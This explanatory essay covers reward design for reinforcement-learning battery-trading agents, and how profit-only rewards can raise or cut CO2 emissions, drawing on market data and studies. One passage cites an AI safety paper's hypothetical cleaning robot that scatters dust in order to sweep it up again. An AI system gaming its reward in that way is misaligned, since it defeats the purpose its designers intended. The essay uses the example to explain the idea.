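# Reward design for reinforcement-learning agents with a profit objective and an emissions objective

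## Reinforcement learning, rewards and the cost of emissions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score. Reward design is the choice of what that number measures. When a company trains such a program to trade, the obvious measure is money. But trading also has effects that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and a program that learns to earn more may increase or reduce those emissions.

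One example is a grid battery, which is large enough to trade on the electricity market. Its owner earns money by arbitrage, buying electricity when the price is low and selling it when the price is high. The battery burns no fuel, but its trades change how much coal and gas other plants burn, which sometimes lowers emissions and sometimes raises them.

### A battery as a learning agent

Every reinforcement-learning problem has an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a scheme in which the agent feeds its current state into a policy, the policy returns an action, and the environment sends back an observation that the agent uses to update its state. For the battery, the agent is the control software, and the environment is the battery hardware and the market. The state is the information the software uses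 to choose an action, such as the hour, the current price and how full the battery is. The actions are to charge, wait or discharge.

The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. A person could write a crude one by hand: charge when the price is below €55, discharge when it is above €75, and otherwise wait. A learned policy is usually represented by a neural network and can respond to far more situations than a person could practically write rules for.

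A battery's physical limits constrain any policy. In the battery model of *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the stored energy cannot fall below zero or exceed the capacity, charging power has a maximum, and some energy is lost during both charging and discharging. Round-trip efficiency is the share of the energy put into a battery that comes out again. At 90%, an operator who buys 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) to charge the battery has 9 to sell.

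The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, here the profit or loss of that hour. Suppose the battery buys 10 MWh at €50, waits for some hours, and sells the remaining 9 MWh at €80. The rewards are −500, then a run of zeros, then +720. Their sum, €220, is the return, and the return is what training tries to maximise. The distinction matters for a battery, because an agent that looked only at the next reward would never charge while electricity had a positive price. In general notation the return is

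r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Over a single day a designer can simply set it to 1. Since prices vary from day to day, designers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over the days it might meet.

Deep Q-learning is a common way to learn a policy. A neural network estimates the return that will follow from each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and corrects the estimates as it receives actual rewards. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) applies this method to a battery and adds a fourth action, "stop", to the usual three.

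*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) contains a small example of this method. The agent's state consists of the hour, the price, the local electricity demand and the battery's charge level, with no measure of CO2. Its reward is the negative of the site's running cost. After training on 300 repetitions of one artificial day, the agent ran that day at a cost of $180.19, compared with $191.58 without a battery and $216.34 with a simple fixed charging cycle. A battery under a poor policy was therefore worse than no battery. Because the agent was trained and tested on the same day, the result shows that the loop of states, actions and rewards works, but it is little evidence of how the agent would perform on another day.

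### One price, one marginal plant

Understanding the role of CO2 requires knowing how an electricity market sets its price. In Europe's day-ahead market, as the industry association Eurelectric (2026) explains, each generator bids a quantity and the cost of producing it. The market operator ranks the bids from cheapest to most expensive, in what is called the merit order. Wind, solar, hydro and nuclear plants come early, and plants that must pay for fuel come late. The operator accepts bids in this order until supply meets demand. The last plant needed is the marginal plant, and its bid sets the price for everyone, including a wind farm with costs close to zero.

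The European Commission's *Redesigning the European electricity market* reviews reform proposals that followed the gas price spikes after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, including the abolition of marginal pricing. European batteries still trade under that rule.

Here is an invented market with three plants:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Cost (€ per MWh) | Emissions (tonnes CO2 per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
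| Wind | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Coal | 400 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Gas | 300 | 80 | 0.4 |

When demand is 200 MW, wind is marginal and the price is zero. At 600 MW, coal is marginal and the price is €50. At 900 MW, the operator needs gas, and every generator it dispatches receives €80.

If demand rises slightly from 600 MW, the coal plant supplies the extra electricity because the wind farm is already at full output and gas is more expensive. The coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 for each extra MWh. This is the marginal emissions rate, the extra CO2 emitted when electricity demand rises by one unit at a given time. The marginal plant sets both the price and the marginal emissions rate because its output changes with demand.

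Dupont, Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage*, express this as two curves over total demand. The merit-order curve gives the cost of the most expensive plant in use, and the emission curve gives that plant's emission rate. Because the operator sorts the plants by cost and not by emissions, the merit-order curve never falls as demand grows, but the emission curve can rise or fall. In the invented market, the emission curve goes from 0 to 0.9 to 0.4.

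Real grids are more complicated than the hourly battery example. PJM's *Marginal Emissions Rate*, a primer from the operator of a large American grid, explains that when a transmission line is full, several plants can be marginal at once, each covering part of any extra demand. The set of marginal plants can also change completely from one five-minute interval to the next. In the European Union, day-ahead prices have changed every 15 minutes instead of every hour since October 2025, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU’s new power pricing interval boosts BESS profit potential* (2025). The logic of the example is the same at any interval.

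The two curves show how a battery affects profit and emissions. The earlier trade bought 10 MWh at €50 per MWh and sold 9 MWh at €80 per MWh. While the battery charges, it adds demand, and the coal plant emits 9 more tonnes. While it discharges, it replaces 9 MWh from the gas plant and saves 3.6 tonnes. The owner earns €220 and total emissions rise by 5.4 tonnes. If the battery had charged in an hour with surplus wind power, charging would have cost nothing and added no emissions, and the same sale would have brought in €720 and cut emissions by 3.6 tonnes.

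A battery makes a profit by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and it cuts emissions by charging when generation is clean and discharging when it is dirty. These times don't always coincide, which may be why the earlier studies that Dupont and colleagues review disagree. Some find that storage raises emissions, some that it lowers them, and some that it does either depending on the market. Very roughly, trading for profit cuts emissions where the more expensive plants are also dirtier, by enough to make up for the energy a battery loses.

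### Why profit leaves emissions out

The 5.4 tonnes from the coal trade are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker and doesn't count towards the decision-maker's profit. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply this old economic idea to AI systems. They say an externality exists whenever a system affects others who have not agreed to it and are not compensated. Externalities can also be good. The windy-hour trade avoids 3.6 tonnes of emissions, and in a market without a carbon charge nobody pays the battery's owner for that.

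No one charges the owner for the climate damage from emissions, so the damage does not appear in the owner's profit or in a reward copied from it. More training does not correct this omission, because a better-trained agent finds more of the profitable trades regardless of their emissions.

A government can create the missing payment with a carbon levy, a charge per tonne of CO2 that emitters pay through a tax or a permit market. The coal plant then bids higher, which raises the price in coal hours, so the battery pays for some of the damage when it charges, even though it owes no levy itself. The share it pays for depends on the size of the levy. Just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions carry a direct carbon price, and the average price is nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Dupont and colleagues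 cite an estimate of $162 for the harm done by a tonne emitted in 2020, and an average European Union permit price of €66.5 in 2024. At $162 a tonne, the coal trade does about $875 of damage and earns €220.

### Two objectives and the Pareto front

A designer can score profit and emissions separately. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework in which the agent receives a list of numbers after each step, one per objective. For the battery, the list holds the hour's profit and the CO2 that the hour's trading adds, with a minus sign on the CO2 so that higher is better for both. Charging on coal scores (−500, −9) and selling in the gas hour scores (+720, +3.6), so the return of the whole trade is (220, −5.4).

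Single numbers always fall into an order, and pairs often do not. What remains is dominance: one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, which means that nobody can improve them on one objective without losing on another. Four invented policies for one battery over a year show how far this gets a designer:

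| Policy | Profit (€ per year) | Change in emissions (tonnes per year) |
|---|---|---|
| A: make every profitable trade | 100,000 | +600 |
| B: as A, but skip low-margin trades that charge on coal | 85,000 | +150 |
| C: charge at 2 a.m. and sell at 6 p.m., every day | 70,000 | +250 |
| D: charge only when wind is marginal | 45,000 | −300 |

B dominates C because it earns more and emits less, so nobody should choose C, whatever they think about the climate. A, B and D form the Pareto front, and dominance cannot rank them. Moving from A to B gives up €15,000 to avoid 450 tonnes, about €33 a tonne. Moving from B to D avoids another 450 tonnes for €40,000, about €89 a tonne. Someone who would pay €20 to avoid a tonne should run A, someone who would pay €50 should run B, and someone who would pay €100 should run D.

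In practice, designers seldom draw up such a table. They combine the objectives into one reward, train the agent, and adjust the mixture until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is half-blind, because the designer sees only the mixtures tried so far and may miss a much better policy. In their example, the controller for a wet clutch has to engage it quickly and smoothly. A first study used a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later one compared several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies. Hayes and colleagues also object to leaving this decision to the engineer. Whoever picks the mixture also sets the price of a tonne of emissions, and that choice arguably belongs to the owner or to a government.

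### Coincidental alignment

The most profitable policy in the table above also has the highest emissions, but this depends on which power plants are in the market. If the invented market replaced its coal plant with more gas, the only profitable trades would be those that buy wind power and displace gas, so every profitable trade would cut emissions. An agent rewarded only for profit would then lower emissions as reliably as one with an emissions penalty.

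This is coincidental alignment, in which an agent serves a social goal only because doing so is also profitable in its present setting. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the profit-only agent is directly aligned because it pursues its operator's goal. Its social alignment, which covers everyone the system affects, is a by-product of the wind and the gas in that setting.

As long as the market stays as it is, an observer could not tell the two agents apart by watching them trade. If the coal plant returns and both agents keep learning, the profit-only agent will take the coal trade for its €220 profit. The other will decline it if its penalty exceeds about €41 a tonne, because the penalty on 5.4 tonnes of emissions would then exceed the profit. A policy frozen before coal returned, however, would have no experience of coal hours, so a penalty in its old reward would not guarantee how it acts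 in them. Coincidental alignment is especially vulnerable to such a distribution shift, a change between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it meets in use.

The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an older, related idea called "side-effect alignment". Its example is a cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. The floor gets clean, until the robot finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. The paper is about a trained system that has developed a goal its designers did not choose. The battery's case is simpler, because the designer chose profit and the agent pursues profit. But the paper's explanation of why such arrangements hold up for a while still fits the battery well. One behaviour promotes both goals at once, such as sweeping for the robot or charging in windy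 hours for the battery.

A designer therefore has to determine whether pursuing profit alone would reduce emissions in the market where the agent will trade and, if not, what else the reward should include. Before training starts, the designer can largely answer the first question by listing the local power plants with their costs and emission rates. Answering the second requires, in addition to these data, a judgement about what a tonne of CO2 is worth.

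## When does maximising profit also cut emissions?

An agent that learns only from profit will cut emissions if the cleaner action is also more profitable. This can happen in three ways. The agent may pay for an input that causes emissions, such as fuel. The price at which it trades may happen to move with emissions. Or a rule may make someone pay for the emissions themselves. A grid battery depends mainly on the link between price and emissions, which is the easiest of the three to lose because nobody designed or maintains it.

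### Fuel bills, prices and rules

Maximising profit also cuts emissions, in the simplest case, when the agent wastes less fuel. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the profit of a gas plant it controls. Burning 1 MWh of gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of CO2. At 50% efficiency, the plant burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so it emits 0.4 tonnes. If the agent finds settings that raise the efficiency to 52%, the gas bill and the emissions per MWh of electricity both fall by about 4%. This holds at any gas price, because the CO2 comes from the gas. But total emissions can still rise, because a plant that is cheaper to run may run for more hours. An owner with a choice of fuels may also save money by switching from gas to coal, which emits more.

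The link between profit and lower emissions is very weak for a battery. The owner pays for the energy lost between charging and discharging, and so has a reason to reduce that loss. But the CO2 comes from other companies' power plants, and the owner pays for their fuel only through the price of electricity.

Some rules deliberately link profit to emissions by putting a price on carbon. European power plants need a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, so Dupont and colleagues calculate a plant's cost from its fuel price, its efficiency and the permit price. *Designing Carbon Policy with Profit-Maximising Energy Storage* (Siddiqui and Sioshansi, 2025) compares two ways of running a power system with storage. In one, a central planner counts the damage from carbon and cuts fossil generation in proportion to it. In the other, a policymaker sets a carbon tax and leaves the generators to maximise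 profit.

A rule can also restrict the battery directly. *Profitable Emissions-Reducing Energy Storage* (2019) models a grid with 30% renewable power where storage is not allowed to increase emissions. Without a carbon price, the restriction lowered the grid's annual emissions by about 3% and raised overall costs by about 0.1%. With a carbon price, storage did not tend to increase emissions even without the restriction.

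Where no such rule exists, or the levy is too low to matter, a battery's effect on emissions depends on whether electricity is dirtier when it is more expensive.

### The profit and emissions of one trade

Dupont and colleagues turn this into a test that needs only a few numbers. Suppose a battery charges while plant *m* is marginal and sells while plant *n* is marginal. The plants cost c_m and c_n euros per MWh and emit e_m and e_n tonnes per MWh, respectively. The battery's round-trip efficiency, as a fraction, is η.

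To sell 1 MWh, the battery first has to buy 1/η MWh, which is 1.11 MWh at an efficiency of 0.9. The purchase costs c_m/η and the sale earns c_n. Before operating costs, the profit per MWh sold is therefore

c_n − c_m/η

Multiplying by η gives the profit per MWh bought, ηc_n − c_m. The trade pays if this covers the operating costs:

ηc_n − c_m ≥ c_s(1 + η)

Here c_s is the cost of moving 1 MWh into or out of the battery. For every MWh that goes in, η MWh comes out, so a total of 1 + η MWh moves in or out.

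The emissions take one more line. Charging makes plant *m* generate an extra 1/η MWh, which adds e_m/η tonnes. Selling lets plant *n* generate 1 MWh less, which removes e_n tonnes. The change in emissions per MWh sold is

e_m/η − e_n

Only the efficiency appears in both formulas. Profit also depends on the two plants' costs, and emissions also depend on their emission rates, so a very profitable trade can raise or lower emissions.

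Take a battery with an efficiency of 0.9 and no operating costs, which charges at €40 and sells at €60. One of the two marginal plants burns gas and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and the other burns coal and emits 0.9. The table shows the trade for each ordering, per MWh sold:

| | Gas is cheap, coal is dear | Coal is cheap, gas is dear |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of charging | €44.44 | €44.44 |
| Revenue from the sale | €60.00 | €60.00 |
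| Profit | €15.56 | €15.56 |
| CO2 added by charging | 0.44 t | 1.00 t |
| CO2 avoided by selling | 0.90 t | 0.40 t |
| Change in emissions | −0.46 t | +0.60 t |

If one agent is trained in each market, with profit as the reward and a state containing the hour, the price and the charge level, both agents receive the same numbers at every step. Starting from the same random settings, they would end up with the same neural network. Inspecting the policy, the trades or the accounts could not reveal which agent is raising emissions, because the difference lies entirely in the power plants. Adding the marginal emissions rate to the state would not help much, because an agent rewarded for profit would use it only to the extent that it helped to predict prices.

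The harmful ordering was long the normal one in the United States. Revesz and Unel (2018), in *Managing the Future of the Electricity Grid*, point out that coal plants have historically generated more cheaply than gas plants, so coal covered the hours of low demand and gas came on at the peaks. They challenge the belief, which they describe as standard in policy circles, that more storage necessarily reduces emissions.

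### What energy losses change

If batteries were lossless, a designer would only have to check that the more expensive plants also emit more. Real batteries lose energy, so the difference in emissions must also be large enough to make up for the loss. By the formula, at an efficiency of 0.9, the displaced plant must emit at least 11% more per MWh than the plant that charges the battery.

Suppose the €40 plant emits 0.40 tonnes per MWh and the €60 plant, which is slightly less efficient and pays more for its gas, emits 0.42. The more expensive plant is also the dirtier one, and the trade earns the same €15.56 as before. But charging adds 0.44 tonnes and selling avoids only 0.42, so emissions rise slightly.

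If all plants burned the same fuel at the same price and had no other costs, any trade that was profitable after energy losses would also cut emissions, because each plant's cost would be proportional to its emissions. Trades between an efficient gas plant and an inefficient one come fairly close to this. When the plants burn different fuels, or pay different prices for the same one, a profitable trade may raise emissions.

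A more efficient battery is often better for the climate because it wastes less energy, but efficiency also determines which trades are profitable. Dupont and colleagues study five kinds of storage, including a hypothetical one with no losses. The table applies their efficiencies to the coal and gas plants of the invented market in the previous section, where coal costs €50 and emits 0.9 tonnes and gas costs €80 and emits 0.4. It leaves out operating costs, and the last two columns are per MWh sold.

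| Storage | Round-trip efficiency | Profit from charging on coal and displacing gas | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 37.5% | −€53.33 | no trade |
| Pumped hydro | 76% | €14.21 | +0.78 t |
| Compressed air | 79.5% | €17.11 | +0.73 t |
| Lithium-ion battery | 90% | €24.44 | +0.60 t |
| Perfect storage | 100% | €30.00 | +0.50 t |

Hydrogen storage loses so much energy that it would have to buy 2.67 MWh of coal power to sell 1 MWh, which is unprofitable at these prices. It would trade only when it could charge on wind power. Coal trades become profitable at an efficiency of 62.5%. Improving a store from 60% to 65% would therefore take it from making no coal trades to making coal trades that add almost a tonne of emissions per MWh sold. Further improvements reduce the added emissions per MWh sold, but they may also make more coal trades profitable on days when the price gap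 is small.

### From one trade to a whole market

An agent makes many trades, and a large trade can change which plant is marginal. Dupont and colleagues prove two results that keep the single-trade formula usable in these cases. First, the most profitable schedule for a day can be split into pairs of purchases and sales in which no pair loses money. Second, each pair's emissions per MWh sold lie between the lowest and highest values of e_m/η − e_n among the profitable combinations of plants. This also holds for trades that move the price, and the average over all the battery's trades lies in the same range.

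For a battery with 90% efficiency in the invented market, three combinations pay:

| Charges on | Displaces | Profit per MWh sold | Change in emissions per MWh sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Coal | €50.00 | −0.9 t |
| Wind | Gas | €80.00 | −0.4 t |
| Coal | Gas | €24.44 | +0.6 t |

The range runs from −0.9 to +0.6, so the list of plants isn't enough to tell whether maximising profit cuts emissions in this market. That depends on how often each combination occurs, which the designer would have to estimate by simulating the market with realistic demand and weather. In other markets the list is enough. If there were no coal plant, only the second row would remain, which is the previous section's case of coincidental alignment. Only the last row remains without the wind farm, and an agent that maximises profit then raises emissions at any level of demand. Because the range doesn't depend on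 demand, a market operator could recalculate it each day as fuel prices change.

When the range includes both signs, Dupont and colleagues prefer to limit each trade rather than only require a yearly total of zero or below, because an agent whose clean trades offset its dirty ones depends on outside conditions to supply the clean ones. In the invented market, three sales that replace gas with wind cancel out two sales that replace gas with coal. If the wind then drops for a month, only the coal trades are left, and emissions rise even though the policy hasn't changed.

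The range covers only trades that make money, which limits its use for reinforcement learning. The model plans each day with that day's demand already known, whereas a learned policy has to predict it. If an agent charges at €50 while coal is marginal, expecting a high evening price, and then has to sell while wind is marginal, it loses money and adds a full tonne of emissions per MWh sold, which is well outside the range. The bounds describe a trained agent, so a partly trained one can do worse.

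### Why the cheapest schedule is not the cleanest

Dupont and colleagues prove that if every generator and the battery each maximise their own profit, the resulting schedule is the one a single planner would choose to meet demand at the lowest total cost. The market price in each hour equals the planner's cost of supplying one more MWh. Because the result concerns only cost, it doesn't show that competition keeps emissions low.

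In the coal trade from the previous section, generation cost €500 more at the coal plant and €720 less at the gas plant, so the total cost of meeting demand fell by €220, which is exactly the battery's profit. As long as trades are too small to move the price, the battery's profit equals the system's saving, so the planner and the battery's owner want the same trades.

The proof assumes that generators and the battery's owner take prices as given and bid their true costs, that each plant's cost per MWh is constant, that consumers do not react to prices within the day, and that no transmission line is full. Owners of batteries large enough to move prices have a reason to trade less, because each further trade narrows the price gap they profit from. Sioshansi (2009) found that merchant owners generally use their storage less than would be best for society. The equivalence still holds with some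 realistic complications, such as start-up costs and limits on how fast a plant can change its output.

The planner minimises total cost, which has no separate term for emissions. At a demand of 600 MW in the invented market, coal is the cheapest way to supply the 300 MW that wind can't cover. It costs €15,000 an hour and emits 270 tonnes, while gas would cost €24,000 and emit 120 tonnes. The planner therefore picks coal, and so does the market. The €220 trade likewise lowered the system's cost but added 5.4 tonnes of emissions.

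A carbon levy adds emissions to a plant's costs. If plants paid for all the damage they do, the cheapest schedule would also have the lowest sum of generating costs and climate damage. It would still not have the lowest emissions, because the planner would accept a tonne of CO2 whenever avoiding it cost more than the damage. At present levies, the cheapest schedule is further from the least harmful one.

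The theorem implies that, in a competitive market, the better a reinforcement-learning agent is trained on a profit reward, the closer the battery gets to the least-cost schedule. A designer can calculate that schedule from the plant data by linear optimisation, and so estimate a well-trained agent's emissions in advance.

### Texas, where storage kept coal plants running

Carson and Novan (2013) analysed a model with two periods, one cheap and one expensive, and identified conditions under which storage raises emissions. Dupont and colleagues extend that analysis to many periods. Carson and Novan also applied their analysis to the Texas grid, and the economist Mark Jacobsen describes the results in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Economics and Policy of Large-Scale Battery Storage*.

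In Texas, each additional MWh of stored electricity added a net 0.19 tons of CO2, even though the state had the largest share of wind and solar power of any American grid (8% in the 2011 data). The wind tended to keep blowing at night while demand fell, and the price occasionally dropped below zero. Storage allowed wind farms to keep running on nights when the operator would otherwise have cut them back, but it also made it profitable to keep coal plants running overnight. The increase was well below the 0.6 tonnes added when storage only replaces gas power with coal power, as expected when some of the charging is clean.

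Jacobsen compares this study with one by Holland and Mansur (2008) on real-time pricing, which encourages households to move their consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by doing the laundry at night. Pollution rose slightly there too. Moving a load of laundry doesn't lose energy in a battery, so those losses can't be the whole explanation. Anything that shifts demand from expensive hours to cheap ones raises pollution if the cheap hours are dirtier.

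He doesn't expect the pattern to last. The data come from the 2000s and the years just after, when coal was a large part of the grid. Storage helps every power source that is slow to adjust its output, so once the coal plants have closed, it will mostly help wind, solar and nuclear.

### The Dutch market in 2019 and 2022

The Dutch study by Dupont and colleagues shows how quickly the answer can change within one country. They simulated the day-ahead market for every day of 2019 and 2022, using daily prices for gas, coal and EU carbon permits and forecasts of demand and renewable output. Their data cover 36 fossil and nuclear facilities in 2019 and 38 in 2022, each with its own capacity, efficiency and emission rate. They added one of the five kinds of storage and recalculated the least-cost schedule. The emissions are therefore those of an ideal profit-maximiser, so the study is a good guide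 to which behaviour earns the most reward, but it did not observe any real battery.

In 2019 every kind of storage reduced emissions, and larger and more efficient stores reduced them more. The percentage reductions were small, but a 0.7% cut in Dutch electricity emissions came to more than 214,000 tonnes. Within the usual range of demand, the more expensive plants were mostly the more polluting ones, and on some days coal cost more than gas. Pumped hydro's worst trade still raised emissions by 0.64 tonnes per MWh sold, but none of the hydrogen trades raised emissions.

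In 2022, some kinds of storage still cut emissions while others raised them, and efficiency no longer predicted which. Gas was now consistently more expensive than coal, so storage often raised emissions by replacing gas power with coal power. But demand was lower and renewable output higher, so storage could charge on surplus wind and solar power for more hours, which reduced emissions.

Hydrogen, the least efficient of the five, achieved the largest reduction that year. Most of the coal trades were unprofitable for it, so it charged mainly on surplus renewable or nuclear power. It also made the dirtiest single trade in the study, at 1.96 tonnes per MWh sold, nearly three times the emission rate of the dirtiest power plant. When the price gap was wide enough to make charging on fossil power profitable, hydrogen's losses meant it had to buy much more power than it sold.

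The match between higher profit and lower emissions in 2019 depended on the EU permit price, which averaged €26 a tonne that year and is included in the simulation's plant costs. When the researchers removed it, most trades raised emissions. In 2022 the permit price averaged €81, which added more to the cost of coal than of gas, but gas prices had risen so far that coal was still cheaper. An agent with the same profit reward in both years would have had no sign that anything except prices had changed.

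The 2022 result is also less firm than the 2019 one, because it assumes that plants can change their output instantly. With realistic limits on how fast they can do so, all five kinds of storage reduced emissions in 2022 as well. Under these limits, slow coal plants keep running through hours when renewables could have supplied the power, and storage saves some of the renewable electricity that would otherwise be wasted.

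This seems to contradict the Texas result, where slow coal plants made storage harmful. The difference may depend on what the coal plants would have done without storage. Storage can make it worthwhile to keep running plants that would otherwise shut down overnight, but if the plants have to run anyway, it can only help use the generation they would displace. I would therefore trust the sign of the 2019 result more than that of the 2022 result, and would want any simulation of a new market to include the coal plants' operating limits.

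The range of possible emissions per trade is more reliable. With the limits in place, emissions for about 95% of the battery's traded volume in 2022 were at most 1% above the theoretical maximum.

### More wind and more sun

Dupont and colleagues tested whether more surplus renewable power makes storage cleaner by scaling up Dutch wind and solar output in steps. At first the lithium-ion battery cut emissions by more, because it could charge more often on power that would otherwise have been wasted. As output grew further, the benefit shrank again, almost entirely because of wind.

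Wind blows day and night, so more of it lowers the need for other plants at almost all hours. Suppose the wind farm in the invented market grows from 300 to 1,000 MW, and demand moves between 600 MW at night and 900 MW in the evening. On a windy day, the price is now zero around the clock. The battery can charge for free, but it has no expensive hour in which to sell and no fossil plant to displace. Solar output is concentrated in the middle of the day, so other plants still supply the evening, and the battery's trading volume kept growing as solar output increased.

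More wind and solar generation also reduced the number of trades in which the battery stored power from one fossil plant to replace power from another. In 2019, many of those trades replaced power from an inefficient gas plant with power from a more efficient one, so losing them reduced the battery's emissions benefit. In 2022, having fewer trades reduced the harm, because the lost trades had replaced gas power with coal power.

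## Measuring the emissions an agent causes

The emissions a battery causes occur at power plants elsewhere, so no instrument on the battery's site can measure them. An analyst has to compare the emissions of the whole power system with and without the battery. Only one of these cases actually occurs, so the analyst has to calculate the other. Dupont and colleagues made this comparison in their Dutch simulation, which required the costs and emission rates of every plant.

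Most operators use a shortcut. They multiply the energy the battery trades in each hour by an emission rate for that hour, and add up the results:

change in emissions = Σ mₜ(bₜ − sₜ)

Here bₜ and sₜ are the MWh bought and sold in hour *t*, and mₜ is the emission rate in tonnes per MWh. A positive total means the battery raised emissions. The meter measures bₜ and sₜ directly, so almost all the difficulty is in choosing mₜ.

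The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the grid with no battery when someone is deciding whether to build one, and the same battery trained on profit alone when someone is choosing a reward. Mansfield, Konet and colleagues (2024), in *Supercharging Battery Economics, Shrinking Emissions*, give the example of a battery that adds 7 tonnes of emissions when it trades for profit and avoids 10 tonnes once a buyer also pays its owner for avoided carbon. Emissions under the new schedule are 17 tonnes lower than with profit-only trading, but only 10 tonnes lower than with no battery.

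### Average and marginal rates

A battery's trades change only the marginal plant's output, so the grid's average emissions rate does not measure the emissions the battery causes. The average rate is the grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. It is easy to calculate, and companies use it to report the carbon footprint of the electricity they buy. *Emission-Aware Operation of Electrical Energy Storage Systems* (2025) points out that several storage studies have also relied on it.

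Suppose demand in the invented market is 500 MW in one night hour and 900 MW in one evening hour. The battery buys 10 MWh at night and sells 9 MWh in the evening.

| | Night hour | Evening hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind output | 300 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Coal output | 200 MWh | 400 MWh |
| Gas output | 0 MWh | 200 MWh |
| Total emissions | 180 t | 440 t |
| Average rate | 0.36 t/MWh | 0.49 t/MWh |
| Marginal rate | 0.90 t/MWh | 0.40 t/MWh |

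The plants emit 620 tonnes over the two hours without the battery and 625.4 with it, so the battery adds 5.4 tonnes. The marginal rate gives the same figure, as in the earlier coal trade. The average rate instead gives a cut of 0.8 tonnes, with charging adding 3.6 tonnes and selling avoiding 4.4. The average is misleading here because wind supplies 60% of the power at night, which lowers the average rate, but the wind farm can't produce any more, so the extra power for charging comes from the coal plant.

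The two rates can also disagree on real data. Hancock and Younan-Montgomery (2025), in *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, simulated a year of trading for a 75 MW battery in Victorville, California, using 2024 prices. They work for WattTime, a nonprofit that supplies marginal emissions data and so has an interest in showing that such data matter. When the battery traded only for revenue, emissions rose by 1,387 tonnes at the average rate but fell by 7,677 tonnes at the marginal rate. When it traded to minimise emissions at the average rate, they fell by 3,564 tonnes at that rate but rose by 2,512 tonnes at the marginal rate. If WattTime's marginal rates are roughly right, the average rate gave the wrong sign for the change in emissions both times.

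The likely reason is solar power. It lowers California's average emissions rate on any sunny day, but gas plants still meet most of any extra demand unless the grid is curtailing solar farms, which means holding their output below what they could produce. A reward that penalised emissions at the average rate would train an agent towards the schedule that added 2,512 tonnes.

### Estimating the marginal rate

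No one can watch a grid and see which plant would have responded to a battery that wasn't there. Regression is the oldest of the common ways to estimate it. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Wind can reduce storage-induced emissions at grid scales*, compare the change in a region's emissions with the change in its generation and fit a straight line:

ΔE = m × ΔG

If generation rises by 100 MWh and emissions rise by 60 tonnes, that observation suggests a marginal rate of 0.6 tonnes per MWh. The method fits a separate line to such observations for each hour of the day in each month, 288 lines in all, and the slope of each line is the marginal rate for that hour and month.

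This method is flawed because it averages over different kinds of days. Suppose wind is marginal on half the nights in January and coal on the other half. The regression then gives a rate of about 0.45 for every night, which is wrong for all of them. An agent that learned to charge only on windy nights would get no extra reward for the emissions it avoided.

Newer methods work at a finer scale. The company REsurety uses data from the grid operator to identify the marginal plants at each point on the Texas network every 15 minutes. Mansfield and colleagues base their Texas results on REsurety's emissions rates. *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (2026) derives rates for each location from a model of how the operator dispatches plants.

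These estimates can be fairly accurate when made after the fact. Mansfield and colleagues cite a study that found errors below 6%, though it tested the rates against a simulated grid, and errors may be larger on a real one. An agent, however, has to act on a forecast before the hour is over. Latitude Media's *How to use storage to reduce the grid's emissions* (2026) reports that Tierra Climate, the company behind the Texas study, puts the accuracy of its own emissions forecasts at 80% to 90%.

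A 10% error in emissions rates can greatly change the estimated effect of a battery, because that effect is a small difference between two large numbers. By the main measure of the Victorville study, charging added 23,087 tonnes over the year and discharging avoided 31,069, for a net cut of 7,981. If every rate were 10% too high, the net cut would be too high by the same percentage. But if the rates were 10% too low in charging hours and 10% too high in discharging hours, the true cut would be about 2,600 tonnes. A designer should therefore worry most about errors that differ between the cheap hours, when the battery charges, and the expensive hours, when it discharges.

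### American storage in the coal years

The best-known American results come from data that are now at least about a decade old. In 2015, Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo modelled storage that bought electricity when prices were low and sold it when they were high in 20 regions of the United States, and matched each hour's trades to the power plants likely to respond. *What happens to electricity system emissions when we add energy storage?* (Hittinger, 2018) gives typical emission rates of 950 kg of CO2 per MWh for coal and 500 for gas. Storage mostly charged on coal power and displaced gas power. Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* reports that Hittinger and Azevedo modelled efficiencies from 60% to 100%, and that only storage without any losses could lower emissions.

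Charging storage from a solar farm doesn't necessarily reduce emissions, as an example from Hittinger shows. A solar farm produces 100 MWh at noon, when the marginal plant emits 500 kg per MWh. Selling the power immediately avoids 50 tonnes of emissions. Storing it until 5 p.m. at 80% efficiency leaves 80 MWh to sell, which avoids only 44 tonnes, even though the marginal plant then emits 550 kg per MWh. Storage therefore increases emissions by 6 tonnes. It would have reduced them if the grid had been about to curtail the solar farm, because the power would then have avoided nothing at noon.

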